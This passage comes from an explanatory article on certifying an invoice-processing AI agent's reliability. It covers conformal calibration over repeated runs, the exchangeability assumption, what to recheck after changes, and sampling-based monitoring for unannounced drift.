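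Routing still requires correct labels for all of these cases and for the cases used to choose the threshold. It lets the company apply what it learned from a labelled sample to invoices that nobody will label, if those invoices are similar enough to the sample.

READY's formula also does not account for the size of an error. The framework allows an additional limit on losses, such as the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. But in a test of 375 cases, the worst 1% is about four cases, and Chatrath and colleagues recommend reporting that the evidence is insufficient if the tail contains too few cases.

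### Conformal calibration

*Conformal calibration* uses labelled cases to set a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) applies it to repeated runs.

For each labelled case, the evaluator runs the system several times and ranks its answers by how often they appear. The case's score is the rank of the right answer. In the earlier chair invoice example, ten runs gave "hold for missing goods" six times, "hold for price" twice and "release" twice. The most common answer is right, so the case scores 1. If no run gives the right answer, the score is one more than the number of different answers, which stands for "none of these".

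Suppose the company does this for 299 labelled invoices and wants 95% reliability. It takes the 285th-lowest score, because 285 is 95% of 300. If a new invoice is the same sort as the others, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 300 positions, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no higher than the 285th score. If the right answer came first on 290 of the labelled invoices, the 285th score is 1, and the company can use the most common answer alone. If it came first on only 280, the 285th score is at least 2, and the company has to consider more than one answer.

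The resulting list is guaranteed, at least 95% of the time, to contain an acceptable answer or carry a warning that the right answer may be missing. This guarantee holds no matter how biased the agent is, because a worse agent produces longer lists or more warnings.

Mouzouni also defines the *reliability level* as the number of labelled cases on which the most common answer was right, divided by one more than the total number of labelled cases. Here it is 290/300, or 96.7%. This is an estimate rather than a minimum, and the 95% lower bound on the accuracy of the most common answer is about 94.8%.

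In experiments with older models, the levels ranged from 66.5% for GPT-4.1-nano on a general-knowledge test to 96.8% for GPT-4.1 on a test of common misconceptions. The higher figure is weaker evidence because GPT-4.1 labeled its own answers without a reference. Calibrating on a model grader's labels guarantees agreement with that grader, even when the grader is wrong.

The method is better suited to judging a whole task than to sorting invoices. When the threshold was 2, every case with unanimous runs got the warning, even when the answer was correct, so GPT-4.1 triggered it on 72% to 90% of cases in three of the five tests. When there are only two possible decisions, a list containing both "hold" and "release" doesn't help either.

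The guarantee is also an average over all cases. If 4% of invoices were in foreign currencies and the agent got every one of them wrong, a 95% guarantee could still hold. Small calibration sets add uncertainty. With 50 labelled cases and a 90% target, the actual rate can fall below 85% about one time in nine. A 99.9% guarantee needs at least 999 labelled cases.

*Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) offers a guarantee closer to what a payment company wants. It sets a score threshold below which agent runs are automatically rejected, and bounds the error rate among those rejections. It also finds that such guarantees depend heavily on new cases resembling the calibration cases.

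Statisticians call that assumption *exchangeability*. It means that shuffling the labelled cases together with the new one would make no difference to their joint probabilities, so nothing about the new case's position makes it special. Ordinary business changes break it:

- **New suppliers** may send layouts or contract terms that no labelled invoice had. If only the mix of familiar invoices has changed, the company can correct for this by giving some labelled cases more weight, but it can't give weight to a kind of invoice that isn't in the sample.
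- **A new policy** changes the right answers, as the lower approval limit in the *TRACE* example did.
- **A new model version** may rank its answers differently, so the old scores describe an agent that no longer exists.

A fraudster who learns which invoices go through unchecked breaks it too, by sending more of them.

### What to recheck after a change

Chatrath and colleagues attach each result to the exact versions of the agent, its tools and its test cases, and vary the recheck according to what changed. Applied to the payment company, with two rows added for policy and reviewers, their approach looks like this:

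| What changed | What to redo |
|---|---|
| Target or cost of review | Recalculate the threshold from the saved scores and labels |
| Rules for judging a run | Rescore the saved runs if they contain all the necessary data, otherwise run the cases again |
| Model, instructions or tools | Run the agent again on labelled invoices, choose a new threshold and test it on separate ones |
| Suppliers or kinds of invoice | Label a random sample of the new invoices, and send the others to people until the test is complete |
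| Payment policy | Relabel the affected invoices, update the agent's instructions, then repeat the test |
| Reviewers or their workload | Measure $h$ again |

Old labels are still useful when the model changes, because whether an invoice should have been paid doesn't depend on which agent read it. The company can run the new version on the old labelled invoices, with the order and receipt records restored to how they were on the date of the label. This mostly takes computing time.

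If the new threshold fails its test, the company can't adjust it and test it again on the same invoices, because after a few attempts it would find a threshold that passed by luck. Each attempt needs labelled invoices that weren't used to choose the threshold, so the company should keep some in reserve.

### Detecting changes nobody announced

A software provider may update a model without notice, or a supplier may gradually change how it bills. *READY* leaves monitoring for such drift outside its scope, but a payment company needs to do it.

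Two checks can warn of a problem without labels. If the grader usually flags 5.7% of releases and one week flags 9%, something has changed in the invoices, the agent or the grader. Rerunning a fixed set of old invoices every week helps separate these causes, because any change in the results beyond ordinary variation must come from the agent or the grader. Neither check can show whether the error rate among accepted releases has risen.

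For that, people have to keep reviewing a random sample of the releases that the agent finished alone. Suppose they review 300 a month. At the usual error rate of 0.21%, they find 0.6 errors on average. The company could decide to investigate whenever they find three or more:

| Error rate among accepted releases | Chance of an alarm in a given month | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21% (no change) | 3% | About three years |
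| 0.42% (doubled) | 14% | About seven months |
| 1% | 58% | Less than two months |

The sample would soon reveal a fivefold increase in the error rate but could easily miss a doubling for half a year. Pooling six months of results helps a little. Eight or more errors in 1,800 reviews would occur about 4% of the time if the error rate had not changed and about half the time if it had doubled.

While an alarm is under investigation, the company can raise the threshold or send all releases of the affected kind to people. It should also keep sampling at random in quiet months, because Deng's proof requires an assumption about how far the risk has moved since the last audit, and that assumption gets harder to defend with every month that nobody checks.
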